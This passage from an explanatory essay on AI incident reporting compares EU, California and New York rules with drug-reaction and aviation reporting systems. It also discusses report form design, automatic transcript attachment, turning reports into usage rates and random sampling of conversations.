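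Members of the public in California can also report critical incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, but they won't be able to read the reports companies send. According to CalMatters (2025), the state will share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and from 2027 will publish a summary that does not name the models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's authorities have no duty to combine or publish their reports. A user who suspects that others have had the same problem will therefore find little in these systems to confirm or correct her theory.

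### Where the law depends on a judgement about cause

The EU defines an incident as serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, which include death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Article 73, as adopted, requires the provider to report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

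Suppose software misses a tumour on a scan, a doctor trusts the result and the patient dies. The software contributed indirectly to the death, but a provider that sees its product as advice and the doctor as the safeguard may sincerely conclude that the doctor caused it.

The European Commission published draft guidance in 2025 to clarify these terms. According to the law firm Hunton, the guidance counts downtime, unexpected behaviour and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. The EU therefore treats degradation as a possible starting point for a serious incident, but a company still has to link it to a listed harm.

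California's law makes the difference between a model and its harness legally important. According to a California State Assembly analysis, catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". If a model deleted a hospital's records while running inside another company's product, its developer would have to decide how much the model contributed, perhaps without access to that product. The New York governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would address part of this problem by letting a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an outsider has modified its model.

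New York's incident report has four parts, according to the insurance publisher IRMI: the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The date and description are mostly observations, but the reasons are an argument about cause and severity. Members of the public can also report incidents, but an outsider would rarely know whether the developer had been using the model internally.

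The starting point of a deadline also matters. Before the final amendments, Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, described New York's 72 hours as running from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, the 72 hours never begin if the company's staff blame the user. A deadline that runs from the first credible complaint would depend less on the company's theory but would also produce more false alarms.

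### What drug side effects suggest about missing reports

Doctors have reported suspected side effects of drugs for decades, but most side effects still go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review compared the number of reports with the number of reactions that closer monitoring had found. The median under-reporting rate across the studies was 94%.

Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary this much, a regulator can't estimate the true number of cases by multiplying reports by a standard factor. Twenty-seven reports would mean about 675 cases at the Canadian rate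 and about 38 at the Australian one.

Doctors can't report a side effect if they mistake it for a symptom of an illness. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 43 of the 55 health professionals who had never reported a reaction said they would have done so if they had suspected one. Some may never have seen a reaction, but others may have attributed one to something else, much as AI users attribute failures to their own prompts.

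AI companies can adopt the practice of accepting reports based on suspicion, without proof of cause. They should not apply the 94% figure to chatbots, because researchers could calculate it only where hospitals and doctors had looked for reactions independently, and few comparable checks exist for chatbots. A drug also has a known name, dose and composition, whereas a chatbot can change overnight under the same name. However, an AI company may have a complete transcript of the failure, while a doctor has no such record of what a drug did inside a patient.

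### What carries over from aviation

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. In recent years, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it roughly 100,000 accounts of hazards and mistakes annually. NASA removes their names before adding accounts to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days.

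Pilots can thus benefit from reporting, and they report to an organisation that can't punish them. Most chatbot users have no licence to protect, so the same offer would not persuade them. It suits employees of AI companies better, because they understand the systems and may fear for their jobs. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal channel. However, reports made through that channel go to the employer, not to an independent organisation like NASA.

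NASA's public records also conceal the reporter's identity but usually keep the type of aircraft, so readers can look for patterns in reports about one model of plane. California's summaries will leave out the names of AI models, which protects the companies but prevents readers from looking for patterns in reports about one model.

The AI Incident Database gives an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Better aircraft and training contributed to the fall, so the figure does not show how much reporting helped. It also could not have been calculated from NASA's reports, which are voluntary, because it requires a reliable count of deaths and the total distance passengers flew.

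### Separating observations from explanations

A company could easily change the bookkeeper's form. In one box, she would record what she requested, what she received and how she knew it was wrong. In a separate, optional box, she would write what she thinks caused it and choose either "I checked this" or "I suspect this". Staff could then sort reports by symptom before considering anyone's explanation.

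Some editors of the AI Incident Database already do something similar. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for classifying technical causes in which annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential". They also record the passage they relied on and their reasons, so a later editor can revise the label. By 2024 they had applied the scheme to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

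People can disagree about an incident even when they use the same labels. Annotators who used another of the database's schemes, for classifying harm, still disagreed after several rounds of improving the definitions and examples. Paeth and colleagues also think some uncertainty about cause is unavoidable, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

Dropping the explanation box altogether would be a mistake. Staff can use a user's theory, even a wrong one, to decide where to look and to see what she failed to check. If she writes that the assistant "invented a total", an engineer knows that the user may not have looked for missing files.

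### Attaching the record automatically

Software could fill in the fields on a report form that users can't. When the bookkeeper presses a feedback button, the product could attach the transcript, the model and harness versions, the settings, the tools used and the server that handled the request. The identifiers that Claude Code users sent to Anthropic in 2026 gave staff some of this information, which let them rule out a suspected setting.

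A transcript of her work would contain her clients' invoices, so she would need to be able to review it and remove parts before the product sent it. If an app is built on another company's model, the app's developer might have the files while the model's maker has the settings, and neither could reconstruct the failure alone. Paeth and colleagues warn that companies' logs can also be incomplete, damaged or deliberately destroyed.

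An automatic record would help a company more than it would help a public database. Outsiders would still have to trust that the record included everything relevant, such as a hidden limit on the model. If users received a copy with a version number they could quote elsewhere, two people with the same complaint could at least find out whether they had used the same system.

### Turning reports into rates

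A rise in reports may only mean that more people use a product. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate changes in harm from changes in use for conversations in which US users sought support over suicide or self-harm. They counted a chatbot's response as harmful if it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
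| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds while their share fell by nearly half. Someone who saw only the rising number could conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

The fall in the share is less certain than it looks in the table. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate the number of conversations, the researchers applied that figure to both years and to every company's chatbots, so it cancels out when they divide harmful conversations by all conversations. The change in the share therefore comes from OpenAI's test results for successive models, which the researchers extended to competitors. OpenAI tested the models on deliberately challenging conversations,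 so the shares may be too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew at only 59%.

Without OpenAI's figures, they could hardly have made an estimate. By May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini. Companies could help by regularly publishing how many conversations or tasks each version handles, broken down by type of use. A single total would be a poor guide, because an agent that works for six hours has many more chances to fail than a chatbot that answers one question.

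Dividing reports by usage gives reports per use, not the failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out in comparisons of such figures, but users' willingness to report is not always stable. If reports triple while use doubles, reports per use rise by 50%, and the product seems to have got worse. But if the share of failures that people report has also doubled, failures per use have fallen by 25%.

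### Sampling outputs at random

Random checks of conversations do not depend on what users report, and they work well for common failures. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, reviewers who recognize every failure are almost certain to find one that occurs in 1% of conversations. The chance falls to 63% for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations and to 10% for one that occurs once in 10,000. Rare failures are easier to find through user reports, and a company that receives one could then search its records for similar cases.

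Privacy limits this method as well. If a company samples only people who allow it to read their conversations, it may miss lawyers, doctors and others who handle confidential material. Reviewers also have their own folk theories of the model, which may lead them to miss faults. A company could measure how many they miss by adding conversations with known faults to the sample.
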